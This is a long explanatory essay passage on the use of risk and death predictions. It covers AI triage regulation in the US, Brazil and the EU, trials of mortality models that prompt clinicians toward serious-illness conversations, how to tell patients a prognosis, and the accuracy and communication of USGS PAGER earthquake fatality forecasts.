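The 2024 US regulation on disability discrimination has a companion rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. As adopted, the companion rule requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It covers paper flowcharts as well as software, so it applies to a crisis plan built on SOFA.

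Brazil's federal medical council adopted rules on AI in February 2026. CI-IA Saúde (2026), the bulletin of a research centre for AI in health in Minas Gerais, reports that the rules require human supervision and openness about the use of AI, and forbid AI systems from replacing the clinician in sensitive conversations with patients. The bulletin also notes that the rules lack standards for clinical validation and a mechanism for audits. Such standards and audits would have helped most in the dispute over Core-MG.

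The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that sorts emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Hospitals that use them must assign competent staff to oversee them and tell patients that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Public hospitals must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. A patient whose health suffers from a decision based on the system's output can ask the hospital to explain what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision.

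Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Triage software may count as a medical device, so a hospital may want to ask its supplier which deadline the supplier is working to.

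The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A spreadsheet that adds up a patient's SOFA score is probably such a program. If so, the Act's duties on triage systems would not apply when a European hospital used it to rank patients, even though researchers have documented SOFA's racial errors better than those of any other score.

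## Telling clinicians and patients a predicted risk or time of death

Hospitals use most mortality predictions to get doctors talking earlier with seriously ill patients about their wishes, not to decide who gets a bed. The patient may never hear that a program was involved. The prediction for the father in the nursing home, a 30% chance of dying within the year, is of this kind. Nobody wants to take his treatment away, but his doctor has to decide what to do with the number.

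### How a prediction starts a conversation

Most people with cancer die without any recorded discussion of what they want from their care. One reason is that doctors are too hopeful. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within six to twelve months. Some clinicians rely on the "surprise question", asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. *Recognising dying* (Lester, Tavabie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this question identified 11.6% of dying patients in one study and 95.6% in another. About half the patients it identified were still alive a year later.

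A model uses health records, rather than a hunch, to estimate each patient's chance of death within, say, six months, and ranks the patients due to be seen next week by that risk. Doctors then get a list of names and a prompt to hold a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about what the patient understands of the illness, what matters most to them and what treatment they want. Doctors can hold this conversation without mentioning a number.

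In June 2019 the University of Pennsylvania began one of the first randomised trials of this method, at nine cancer clinics. The clinics started in random order, a few every four weeks, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Every Thursday, clinicians at the clinics that had started got an email showing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held. It linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. The list described them as patients "who may benefit from" a conversation. Clinicians who had not opted out also got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment. The program flagged patients at the waiting clinics too, without showing anyone the names, so that the researchers could compare flagged patients in both groups.

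Over 16 weeks, clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of flagged patients' visits without the prompts and 15.2% with them. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics to week 40 and found similar rates, 3.4% and 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who had had such a conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%, and the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Rates of death in hospital, intensive care in the last month and hospice use did not clearly change.

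It is hard to know how much of this was due to the prediction, because the emails, lists and texts all began together. Conversations also became more common with patients the program had not flagged (from 0.9% to 3.0%). Among flagged patients who died, late chemotherapy fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, says that a small number of enthusiastic doctors accounted for most of the increase in conversations, while others doubted that the program had picked the right people.

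The doubters had some grounds. Only 795 (35.2%) of the 2,261 patients the program rated as high risk had died by the end of the trial, and 622 of the 1,417 patients who died had a rating below the cut-off. A 10% cut-off makes sense for offering a talk, because little is lost if the talk comes early, but it would be a terrible cut-off for stopping treatment.

### What newer trials found

Later trials have mostly confirmed that prompts get doctors to act, but they raise doubts about whether the prediction of death is what makes the prompts work. In *Automated patient selection and care coaches to increase advance care planning* (2024), Gensheimer, Teuteberg and colleagues at Stanford used a survival model to pick people with metastatic cancer who probably had less than two years to live. Doctors recorded the prognosis, and trained care coaches held the rest of the conversation. In *Impact of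 Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (2025), Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues at Duke University randomly chose 35 of 70 hospital doctors to get an email and a page whenever a model rated one of their patients as likely to die soon.

Two other trials did not use a mortality model. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tennessee trial that used a score counting risk factors from a medical guideline. Patients above a threshold got a referral to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress, unless their oncologist cancelled it within 48 hours and gave a reason. The PATH-SIC trial, described in The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care*, selected patients whose treatments doctors associate with a poor outlook. Its rates in the table come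 from EMJ's *‘Nudges’ Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer*.

| Trial | What the researchers counted | Without prompts | With prompts to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Flagged patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Stanford | Visits followed by a recorded prognosis | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Duke | Flagged patients whose own doctor recorded a planning talk | 19.6% | 34.7% |
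| Tennessee | Patients who saw a palliative care specialist | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| PATH-SIC | Patients with a recorded conversation within 60 days | 10.7% | 16.7% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be compared to find the best method. At Duke, the gap shrank to 52.8% against 42.8% when the researchers counted planning talks by any clinician, and with only 314 patients it could have been due to chance. The prompts may have partly changed who held the talk. In PATH-SIC, prompting patients instead of doctors made no difference.

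Giving a doctor a better forecast seems to change little by itself. In Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 oncologists estimated how long three invented lung cancer patients would live, before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The share of answers within a third of a benchmark rose from 55% to about 76%, but the oncologists' advice on palliative care and planning barely moved. (The researchers had built the algorithm's estimates around the benchmark, so an oncologist who simply repeated one counted as accurate.)

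*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompts in 17 intensive-care units. One had clinicians write down how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other had them record whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why. Neither prompt shortened stays or changed the number of deaths. The comfort-care prompt raised discharges to hospice from 7.3% to 10.9% and brought comfort-care orders about a day earlier, while the forecast alone did neither.

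Whether patients feel better as a result is less clear. The Tennessee patients did not report a better quality of life or feel more heard, although only 78 people answered the final survey. A 2026 review by Hou and colleagues, summarised in *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, found the strongest gains in consultations and planning notes, and weaker ones in hospice use, intensive care and families' psychological state. A trial that began in 48 American hospitals in February 2026 should tell us more because, according to its listing on Syfrah, it will survey patients. Veeva's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary and Specialist Services for Palliative Care* gives the planned enrolment as 78,302. Patients whose predicted risk of dying within a year is 95% or more will get a specialist palliative consultation unless a clinician cancels it. The results are probably at least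 four years away, and hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic already use similar software.

### What 40% means for a hundred people

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 cancer patients a 40% chance of dying within six months, close to the 35% or so predicted for the typical flagged patient in Pennsylvania. About 40 of them will die in that time, though chance could easily make the number anything from 30 to 50. The model can't identify which patients will die, because it would have given them different scores if its data distinguished them.

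Suppose, for simplicity, that survivors face the same 40% risk in each later six-month period. Of the original 100 patients, 60 are alive after six months, 36 after a year, 22 after eighteen months and 13 after two years. Half have died by about eight months, so a program could print "eight months" beside every name, although a quarter of the patients die within about three months and another quarter live longer than sixteen months.

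One of the hundred asks whether she will be at her granddaughter's wedding in five months. On the same assumption, her chance is about 65%. The family might bring the date forward because of this estimate, but she can't decide from it alone whether to have more chemotherapy. A clinician whom the Harvard Gazette (2025) interviewed warns against using an "is" to settle an "ought". Even a survival chance below 5% doesn't determine what a patient should do, since one person will want to try everything and another will want to go home.

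Newspapers have called such programs "death calculators". The label suggests that everyone has a fixed date of death that the program can calculate, so someone who has read the headline may well take a 40% risk as a certainty. None of the trials tested how different labels affect patients. But the description used for the Pennsylvania list, patients who may benefit from a conversation, was accurate and made the clinician's next step clear.

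### Told without asking

People may object to a mortality prediction because someone told them the number unasked, because a machine produced it, or because a hospital calculated it without their knowledge. The evidence of harm differs for each objection.

Some people don't want to know their prognosis. In interviews between April 2024 and March 2025, 15 doctors and nurse practitioners in British Columbia described patients who like to plan and others who live from day to day. Several feared that a more accurate forecast would take away hope that depended on uncertainty. Others had seen patients come to hope for something different. One remembered a young patient who wanted to spend the year travelling and, after hearing a poor prognosis, could decide how to use the time.

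Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, interviewed 18 trainee family doctors in Canada about an imaginary tool that accurately predicts how many weeks someone has left. The trainees thought the patient should choose whether to know. One worried that a "ticking clock" would darken a family's last weeks together, while another welcomed a "deadline" that doctor, patient and relatives could all accept. Some of their enthusiasm and fear was about a level of certainty that the models in the trials don't provide and no doctor can offer.

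Few studies have measured whether the number distresses patients. When researchers showed another patient's anonymous survival report to 15 people with metastatic cancer and five relatives, some reacted badly to the median survival figure, but every patient who finished the interview wanted the option of having the model used in their own care. There is better evidence on conversations about serious illness. Manz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving clinicians a guide to these conversations reduced patients' anxiety and depression. The trial supports having the conversations, but it doesn't show that patients benefit from hearing a percentage.

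Another fear is that people who discuss dying will accept less treatment and die sooner. In Tennessee, deaths over 24 weeks were about the same with and without the default referral (31.1% and 32.7%). *Palliative care interventions and outcomes in patients with heart failure* pools earlier reviews. Eight of its nine reviews found that palliative care had no significant effect on deaths, but one, covering five studies, found deaths 32% more common among people offered advance care planning, with a plausible range of 4% to 67%. If the increase is real, some of those patients may have chosen comfort over a longer life, as planning is meant to allow, while others may have had doctors who gave up too early. Death counts can't distinguish the two.

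### Told by a machine

In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, 12 of 13 patients with an aggressive brain cancer had concerns about a model that predicts prognosis. Eight feared that it would be wrong. Five gave reasons for distrusting it, and some of them thought that only God knows when a person will die. One said they could lose trust in a surgeon who relied too much on the model, though they thought this unlikely. In *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists* (Rhee, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the 22 participants considered the relationship between doctor and patient more important than how well the AI performs.

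García Abejas (2026), in *Relational–temporal dignity at the end of life*, makes a more philosophical version of the complaint, that predictive software and electronic questionnaires can reduce a dying person to a data profile and crowd out listening and silence. García Abejas proposes tracking how much of their time clinicians spend with patients and how much on screens. A hospital could help test the complaint by measuring this before and after it installs a model.

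The evidence so far is about what people prefer. None of the trials compared hearing a prognosis from a machine with hearing it from a person, and in most of them only the doctor received the machine's prediction. Patients could also trust a predicted figure too much. The people who saw the anonymous survival report generally said they would believe the results completely if their own doctor presented them, so they would probably believe a wrong result too.

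Clinicians may like these tools for their own relief, a reason patients wouldn't share. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, cancer staff expected an objective prediction to ease their own distress when planning end-of-life treatment. One of the British Columbia clinicians thought that citing an algorithm could help when a family suspects a doctor of wanting to free up the bed or of dismissing their faith. Wanting that relief is understandable, but a doctor who uses the program to avoid responsibility no longer "bears the moral weight", in Susienka's phrase.

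### Predicted without knowing it

In 2020 the medical news site STAT found that hospitals often did not tell patients or families about tools that predict who will deteriorate or die, or ask their consent. Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial consent* (2020) reprints part of the investigation. The Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials also went ahead without patients' consent to the prompts, because their ethics boards judged the risk minimal. (The Tennessee researchers did ask consent for their survey.)

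Most of the British Columbia clinicians wanted doctors to get patients' consent before using the tools, at least until there is better evidence on them. A few pointed out that doctors already use risk formulas without asking, and thought consent should be required only for sharing the result. The patients who saw the survival report wanted to know whether their doctors were using the model on them.

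Running the model on everyone has the benefit of not relying on a clinician to ask for a prediction. In Pennsylvania, the prompts had their largest relative effect on low-income patients with Medicaid, raising the share of their visits that included a conversation from 0.9% to 5.2%. Postill and colleagues recommend that clinicians trigger the model when it seems useful, but overoptimistic doctors, who most need the prediction, are the least likely to trigger it.

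Secrecy is most dangerous when institutions use a prediction for more than starting a conversation. Some of the British Columbia clinicians feared that institutions would use predictions to refuse treatment or cut funding. Using predictions this way can also make them come true. Suppose the hundred patients with a 40% risk have that risk with treatment, which would save ten of them, and the hospital withholds it because of their scores. Then 50 die instead of 40. A model trained on those records will give similar patients a 50% risk, and its calibration will look excellent.

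Using a predicted risk of death to find patients who need a doctor's time shows concern for them, while using it to find patients to stop spending money on shows something close to contempt. No one has shown that the models in the trials are being used to cut spending on patients, but a patient who discovers a secret score cannot rule it out, which is a good reason to tell patients in advance.

### What the father's doctor can do

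The nursing home first has to decide whether to predict at all. A prediction is worth making if it leads to help, which requires someone with an hour to talk and a palliative team to call. If the doctor already knows that the father needs this conversation, the program adds little. If the home runs the program on everybody, it can briefly tell residents on admission that it uses software to identify people who might want to talk about future care, that the results don't decide their treatment, and that they can opt out. The home should also check the program's calibration on its own residents, since frail men of 85 may differ a great deal from the patients whose records were used to train it.

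Whether to have the talk and whether to disclose the number are separate decisions. The doctor can begin by asking, "How much would you like to know about what might lie ahead?" If the father asks directly what his chances are, she should answer him. If he doesn't, she can still ask what worries him, who should decide for him if he can't, and whether he would want to go back to hospital. His daughter should not learn the figure before he does, or at all unless he agrees.

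A patient should hear the prediction from someone who knows them and can stay to answer questions. Saying "The computer says 30%" encourages the patient to argue with the computer. A doctor could instead say, "I think there is a real chance that you could die this year, and a program that compares you with similar patients suggests the same." This tells the patient about the program and leaves the doctor responsible for the judgement. The doctor should say it only if they have looked at the result and agree with it.

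Clinicians seem to agree most on giving ranges rather than exact figures. The British Columbia interviewees generally preferred broad periods of time to precise numbers, and Postill and colleagues also recommend ranges. In the experiment with invented lung cancer patients, a range such as "18 to 24 months" improved oncologists' estimates, while a ranking against their other patients did not. None of these studies tested whether ranges upset patients less. A range must also be wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. For the hundred cancer patients, "probably somewhere between a few months and a year or more" would be fair, and "six to ten months" would be false precision. Some patients want the percentage, and withholding it from them would also be disrespectful. The doctor might tell the father, "Of ten men as ill as you are, about three die within a year and seven don't. I can't tell you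 which group you'll be in."

The father must also be able to refuse to hear the figure. *'It's given us the opportunity'* describes a British programme in which patients first get an information sheet and an invitation to talk at their next appointment, ideally with 30 minutes set aside, and can decline. The father's refusal belongs in his notes, with the date, so that a night doctor doesn't tell him the figure by mistake. He may want his daughter to know instead, or want to plan without hearing any odds, and he can change his mind. The home also has to keep the score out of letters and any records he reads online. In Tennessee, a nurse phoned patients to offer a palliative care visit, and 37% of those whose oncologists had let the referral stand did not accept. A man who has asked not to know could guess the prediction from such a call, so the caller needs to read his notes first.

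## Forecasting deaths in disasters

Nothing that happens to the father can show that his 30% was wrong. A forecast of deaths in a whole disaster is easier to check because somebody eventually counts the dead, although the count may take months and people may dispute it. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors earthquakes, has published such forecasts since 2010. Its system, PAGER (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response), usually produces one within half an hour of a large earthquake anywhere in the world.

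### How PAGER makes a forecast

PAGER starts with a map of how hard the ground shook, based on the earthquake's location and size, instrument readings, soil type and reports from people who felt it. The software lays this over a map of where people live and adds up how many were exposed to each level of shaking. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, it estimated that up to 2,866,000 people were exposed to severe shaking and up to 7,000 to violent shaking, according to ReliefWeb's *Myanmar*.

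To estimate deaths from an earthquake, the forecasting system groups people by the strength of shaking they were exposed to. It then multiplies the number of people in each group by a fatality rate, the share of people that shaking of that strength usually kills in the affected country, and adds up the results.

- Strong shaking reaches 1,000,000 of them and kills 1 in 10,000, which makes 100 deaths.
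- Severe shaking reaches the other 200,000 and kills 1 in 500, which makes 400 deaths.
- The forecast is 500 deaths.

The smaller group accounts for four-fifths of the forecast deaths, so a mistake about who was in the worst zone can change the total a lot. If 100,000 people in the first group had actually felt severe shaking, the forecast would rise to 690 deaths.

PAGER is an ordinary statistical model, not a neural network or a language model. Two adjustable numbers for each country fix a curve that shows how the fatality rate rises with the shaking. Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne (2009) explain in *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach* that they set these numbers by applying the curve to earthquakes since 1973 and adjusting it until its results came as close as possible to the recorded deaths. They measured closeness by combining the error in deaths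 with the error as a ratio. If they had used only the error in deaths, a few catastrophes would have determined the curve. If they had used only the ratio, forecasting 20 deaths instead of 10 would have counted as much as forecasting 20,000 instead of 10,000.

Forecasts made this way are rough. USGS's *PAGER FAQ* puts the average error at a factor of five to ten, with better results for deadlier earthquakes. With an error of a factor of five, a forecast of 500 deaths could mean 100 or 2,500. USGS therefore publishes the chance that the toll falls in each of several ranges, along with a colour-coded alert that suggests how large a response the disaster needs. A forecast of 500 deaths gets an orange alert.

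| Deaths | Colour | Suggested response | Chance if the forecast is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Green | None | Under 1% |
| 1 to 99 | Yellow | Local or regional | 16% |
| 100 to 999 | Orange | National | 51% |
| 1,000 or more | Red | International | 33% |

The chances in the last column come from a formula that Jaiswal and colleagues give for the probability that the toll lies between *a* and *b*:

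Φ((ln *b* − ln *e*)/ζ) − Φ((ln *a* − ln *e*)/ζ)

Here *e* is the forecast, ζ measures how far past forecasts for that country have missed, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. If a typical error is a factor of five, ζ is ln 5, or about 1.61. For orange, the two values of *x* are then 0.43 and −1, and 51% of the curve lies between them. The forecast is the middle of the curve, so the real toll is equally likely to be above or below it.

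There is a one-in-three chance that this orange alert should have been red. Two neighbouring colours may be almost equally likely, so the USGS fact sheet *PAGER* (2010) advises users to look at the probabilities.

### Comparing the forecasts with the counts

Jaiswal (2026) reports in *PAGER 2.0* that the system is 95% accurate, mainly at telling harmless earthquakes from serious ones. This spares many people a needless emergency response. But 10,063 of the 10,513 alerts between September 2010 and December 2025 were green, so a system that always issued green alerts would probably score about as well. Only 117 alerts were orange or red. For the deadliest earthquakes, Corrette, Marano and colleagues (2020) found in *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts* that forecasts were within an order of magnitude of the actual toll, so a forecast of 5,000 deaths could precede a toll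 anywhere from 500 to 50,000.

On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. An early PAGER forecast that day gave a 35% chance of between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths (Malay Mail, 2025). Twelve hours after the earthquake, USGS put the chance of more than 10,000 deaths at 71%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shallow Epicenter Raises 35% Probability of Over 100,000 Deaths*. After three days, the count had passed 1,700, according to Rising's *Myanmar hospitals overwhelmed as deaths from cataclysmic earthquake surge past 1,700* (2025). Pacific Disaster Center's *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (2025) later reported more than 3,800 deaths, and the encyclopedia article *2025 Myanmar earthquake* lists 5,456 deaths and 538 people missing.

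Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela 32 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. El Viajero's *Servicio Geológico de EE.UU. estima que número de muertos por terremotos* (2026) reported that the next day officials had counted 32 dead, while PAGER gave a 59% chance of more than 10,000 deaths. By 24 August the official toll was 6,509, according to *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026), an article by DisasterAWARE, a company that sells disaster-tracking software.

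| PAGER forecast | Under 10,000 deaths | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 | Middle estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 12 hours after | 29% | 35% | 36% | about 40,000 | 3,800 to 5,456 |
| Venezuela, first day | 41% | 42% | 17% | about 16,000 | 6,509 |
| Venezuela, 13 July | 19% | 43% | 38% | about 55,000 | 6,509 |

The news reports did not include the middle estimates, but anyone can work them out by fitting a bell curve to the percentages. (The curve for Venezuela's first day also gives a 33% chance of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, as USGS published, so the 2009 formula still seems to apply.) The last forecast for each country was roughly seven to ten times the death count, at or near the limit of the accuracy USGS promises.

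That doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because an outcome with a 19% chance happens about one time in five. Two famous disasters also can't show that PAGER usually overestimates. But in both countries, later versions gave a lower chance to the range that now contains the death count, and in Venezuela that chance dropped from 33% to 18%. USGS had calculated the July version for the second earthquake alone, using an early location well inland. It has since revised the location to the coast, but as of late September it had not rerun the forecast.

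The counts may be wrong too. Venezuela's official number of missing people has stayed at 157 since the day after the earthquakes, while the governor of La Guaira, the worst-hit state, has cited more than 1,500 and non-governmental organisations have cited at least 41,000. If a quarter of those 41,000 are dead and uncounted, the real toll is about 17,000, close to PAGER's first middle estimate. A forecast can make people suspect that a government is hiding deaths, but it isn't proof, because it is not unusual for a forecast to be several times too high.

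### Poor data and slow help

The model has little data for countries with few recorded earthquake deaths. Jaiswal and colleagues found only 30 countries with at least four fatal earthquakes since 1973. They grouped the others with countries that seemed similar in location, buildings, climate and level of development, and used each group's deaths to set the rates. The notes to a US government data set based on these rates, *Expected average annual fatalities from earthquakes*, warn that accuracy can vary by an order of magnitude where records of losses are lacking.

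An underestimate can lead to more deaths. Suppose severe shaking reaches 20,000 people in a country whose group has a death rate of 1 in 500. PAGER forecasts 40 deaths and issues a yellow alert. If most of these people live in mud-brick houses that are much weaker than the neighbours' houses, and 1 in 50 dies, the toll is 400. The alert colour determines which users USGS notifies, so a foreign relief agency might learn of the earthquake from the news a day late. Nobody meant to neglect these people, and they may never learn that a low forecast delayed their help.

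Poverty and war also make the count of exposed people less reliable. Myanmar's Sagaing region, where the 2025 earthquake struck, had 1.3 million displaced people, and a population map may easily put them in villages they had left. PAGER doesn't adjust for the time of day either. Susan Hough, a USGS scientist quoted in Risingbd's *Death toll may surpass 10000 in Myanmar quake* (2025), gave timing as one reason tolls are hard to predict, since the Myanmar earthquake came at midday, when people are awake. The forecast also covers only deaths from shaking, so a tsunami or a fire can make it far too low.

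In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones estimated the first major earthquake in Türkiye at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, when it was really 7.8. Because of this low estimate, the system sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings to people in immediate danger, according to The Decoder. The system doesn't forecast deaths, but an aid agency that trusted a similarly low death forecast would not send help.

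Without a forecast, agencies would have to rely on the first count or on somebody's judgement. Before PAGER, USGS relied mainly on the intuition of the seismologist on duty. First counts are poor guides because they depend on how fast rescuers can work. *Rapid estimation of earthquake fatalities in China using an empirical regression method* reports that officials there usually certify half of all deaths within 23 hours and 80% within 77 hours. Four days after the earthquakes in Venezuela, officials had counted 1,450 dead, 22% of the August total.

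The official toll of 6,509 is about 200 times the 32 deaths known on 25 June, so an agency that planned around the early count would have prepared for a much smaller disaster. PAGER's last forecast of 55,000 was about eight times too high, but both figures call for a red alert, so the error made no difference to the decision to send foreign rescuers. It would matter much more when deciding how many field hospitals to send, or how many to move from a famine elsewhere. USGS argues that waiting for accuracy "may delay response and increase the loss". That seems right in Venezuela, where residents dug by hand and heavy machinery was scarce for days.

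### Language models that read the reports

Researchers have begun to use language models to count deaths faster. *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation* (Wang, Engler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds claims about deaths in social media posts, resolves conflicts between them and uses the result to update a loss forecast. In real-time tests on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022, it collected casualty figures faster than USGS staff did by hand, with comparable accuracy. The staff's work is a high standard for speed but a modest one for accuracy, because people who search public reports can't find deaths that nobody has reported.

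*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a newer system that judges whether individual posts are believable. The system gave a language model more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes, along with PAGER's estimates for the places concerned. The model rated the plausibility of each post's claim from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system then wrote separate reports for different combinations of plausibility and confidence, so that staff could follow up odd but possibly important claims.

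Douglas and colleagues studied whether the ratings would vary and whether they would change the reports, but not how often the ratings were right. PAGER's errors could also affect the ratings. If PAGER underestimates the damage in a poor district, the model may rate a true post about a collapsed street there as implausible. Douglas and colleagues tell the model not to treat PAGER as the truth, but this may not be enough. An emergency office could test the system by checking whether it marks down true posts more often in poor districts than in rich ones.

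### When people resent the number

USGS has evidently faced the complaint that it prices lives, because its FAQ includes the question "is the USGS putting a value on human life?" The question arises because PAGER also forecasts economic losses, and each alert colour has a threshold in both deaths and dollars. Yellow starts at one death or $1 million, orange at 100 deaths or $100 million, and red at 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. A suspicious reader can divide the dollars by the deaths and get $1 million a life at each level.

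USGS replies that the two estimates are independent and that the higher colour always sets the overall alert. This is a good answer, because low damage can never offset a high death toll, as it could if the system traded lives for money. USGS based the thresholds on the kind of response that each level of loss had led to in the past. But economic losses can still raise the alert. For the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, the forecast of deaths was orange and the forecast of economic losses was red, so the overall alert would be red. An overall red therefore doesn't always mean that many people have died, and USGS could prevent some misunderstanding by stating whether deaths or economic losses set the colour.

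USGS also denies that the colours rank earthquakes by importance. But the colours attract attention and money, and someone whose town got a yellow alert while a town in another country got a red one may feel that the world has judged that her dead matter less. She would be mistaking a forecast for a valuation, as the neighbour by the river did, unless governments then acted as if the colours showed whose deaths mattered more.

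People may also resent a forecast that comes while their relatives are still under the rubble. A few days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, a senior official, Jorge Rodríguez, hinted that the toll could reach 10,000. Diario Las Américas' *Jorge Rodríguez deja entrever que cifra de muertos en Venezuela podría ascender* noted that this matched the number of body bags the UN had agreed to supply. It is prudent to order body bags early, but the order is also a casualty forecast, and a mother waiting beside a collapsed tower could take it as a sign that the searchers had given up. They were still searching, and Chilean firefighters brought out a security guard, Hernán Gil, alive after eight days. The official count of people rescued later reached 6,462.

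In the same disaster, Amnesty International criticised the government for not breaking down the official figures by the victims' age, sex or location. Families need those details to find people, and outsiders need them to see who was left unprotected. People who demand better figures on the dead can be acting from the same respect for them as people who object to careless figures.

### Large numbers and small feelings

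Even a careful figure may fail to move people. Psychologists use the term psychic numbing for when people's feelings don't keep up with a growing death toll. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015) describes experiments by Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James. One group read short summaries of a newspaper article about a disaster that had killed either five people or 10,000, and predicted how sad the full article would make them. They expected to be sadder about the 10,000. Another group read the full article and reported being equally sad whether five people or 10,000 had died.

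In a second experiment, some participants read that 15 or 500 people had died and others saw photographs of the supposed victims. The photographs of 500 people made participants sadder than those of 15. Jim Davies, the cognitive scientist who wrote the Nautilus article, doubts that this would work for many thousands of pictures, which would start to look like wallpaper.

These experiments measured sadness after reading about invented or distant events, and people can act generously without feeling much. The results fit Schelling's remark that strangers would rush to help one sick girl, and they are a reason to try other ways of presenting a death toll, but they are too little evidence to base a rule on. A forecaster has no photographs of the dead to show, because nobody yet knows who has died, and illustrating a forecast with a stranger's face would be deceptive. The forecaster can explain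 what help a toll of that size would require. Someone who can't feel the difference between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths may still understand that local hospitals can't cope and that surgeons are needed from abroad.

### Wording, timing, audience and correction

Newspapers described the same forecast for Venezuela in very different ways. The headline of Libertad Digital's *Estados Unidos estima hasta 100.000 muertos por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) said the United States estimated "up to" 100,000 dead. The forecast had no upper limit, since it gave a 17% chance of more than 100,000 deaths. The headline also left out the lower ranges, which were far more likely. Navarro Soler, Casse and colleagues (2026), in *Early data on the devastating twin earthquakes in Venezuela*, gave the count first, which was then 188, and added that the toll would very probably pass 1,000 and could pass 10,000.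 The first-day chances were 92% and 59%, so their wording was accurate, if a little cautious about the second figure. Smith (2026), in *USGS Predicts Potential Death Toll from Venezuela Earthquake*, explained that the range came from an automated model and was not an official toll.

An official could combine the best of these: "Rescuers have found 188 people dead, and that number will rise. A computer model based on past earthquakes suggests that more than 1,000 people have very probably died, and perhaps more than 10,000. We can't tell from it who is alive under the buildings, and we are still searching." Percentages can go in the notes for journalists, though they look more exact than they are, since the estimated chance of more than 100,000 deaths went from 17% to 38% in under three weeks.

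Relief agencies should get the forecast as soon as it exists, because they have to commit people and aircraft quickly. USGS seismologists check orange and red forecasts before release, which can add half an hour, but the delay seems worthwhile if it catches a wrong depth or location. The public version appears on the USGS website, so a government in the affected country can't withhold the figure from families waiting for news. It can issue an early statement that gives the count and a telephone number for reporting missing people, and says plainly that the search is going on.

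Relief agencies also need different information from relatives: an agency needs a range and a map, while a relative needs to know whether anyone has searched a particular building, not the national total. USGS plans to launch PAGER 2.0 in December 2027, with estimates for smaller areas, which should help rescuers choose where to go. But the smaller the area, the more a forecast resembles a prediction about particular people. "Sixty deaths in this district" may be bearable to hear, but for the families of a building's thirty residents, "six deaths in this building" is close to a prognosis. Forecasts that local should go to rescuers first, and officials should announce them only with good reason.

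The river county has an advantage over USGS because it issues its forecast before the flood, while people can still leave. Whenever it gives the predicted number of deaths and the condition that number depends on, it should also say when the last bus leaves.

When a forecast changes, the office should publish the new version with a date and a reason, and keep the old one where people can find it. USGS numbers its versions but doesn't adjust a forecast to match the rising death count, because it is forecasting the final total. That is sensible as long as readers know it. DisasterAWARE corrected its article on Venezuela well. In September the company rewrote it and listed the errors at the top, including its original central claim about where the earthquake began and its understatement of the PAGER forecast. Google, by contrast, took nearly two years to reveal that its Turkish alerts had failed.

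If fewer people die than forecast, officials can explain the difference without saying that "only" 5,000 people died, though they will be tempted to use that word. The county could tell residents, "We forecast forty deaths if nobody left. Nearly everyone left, and three people died." It should then give the three people's names, if their families agree.
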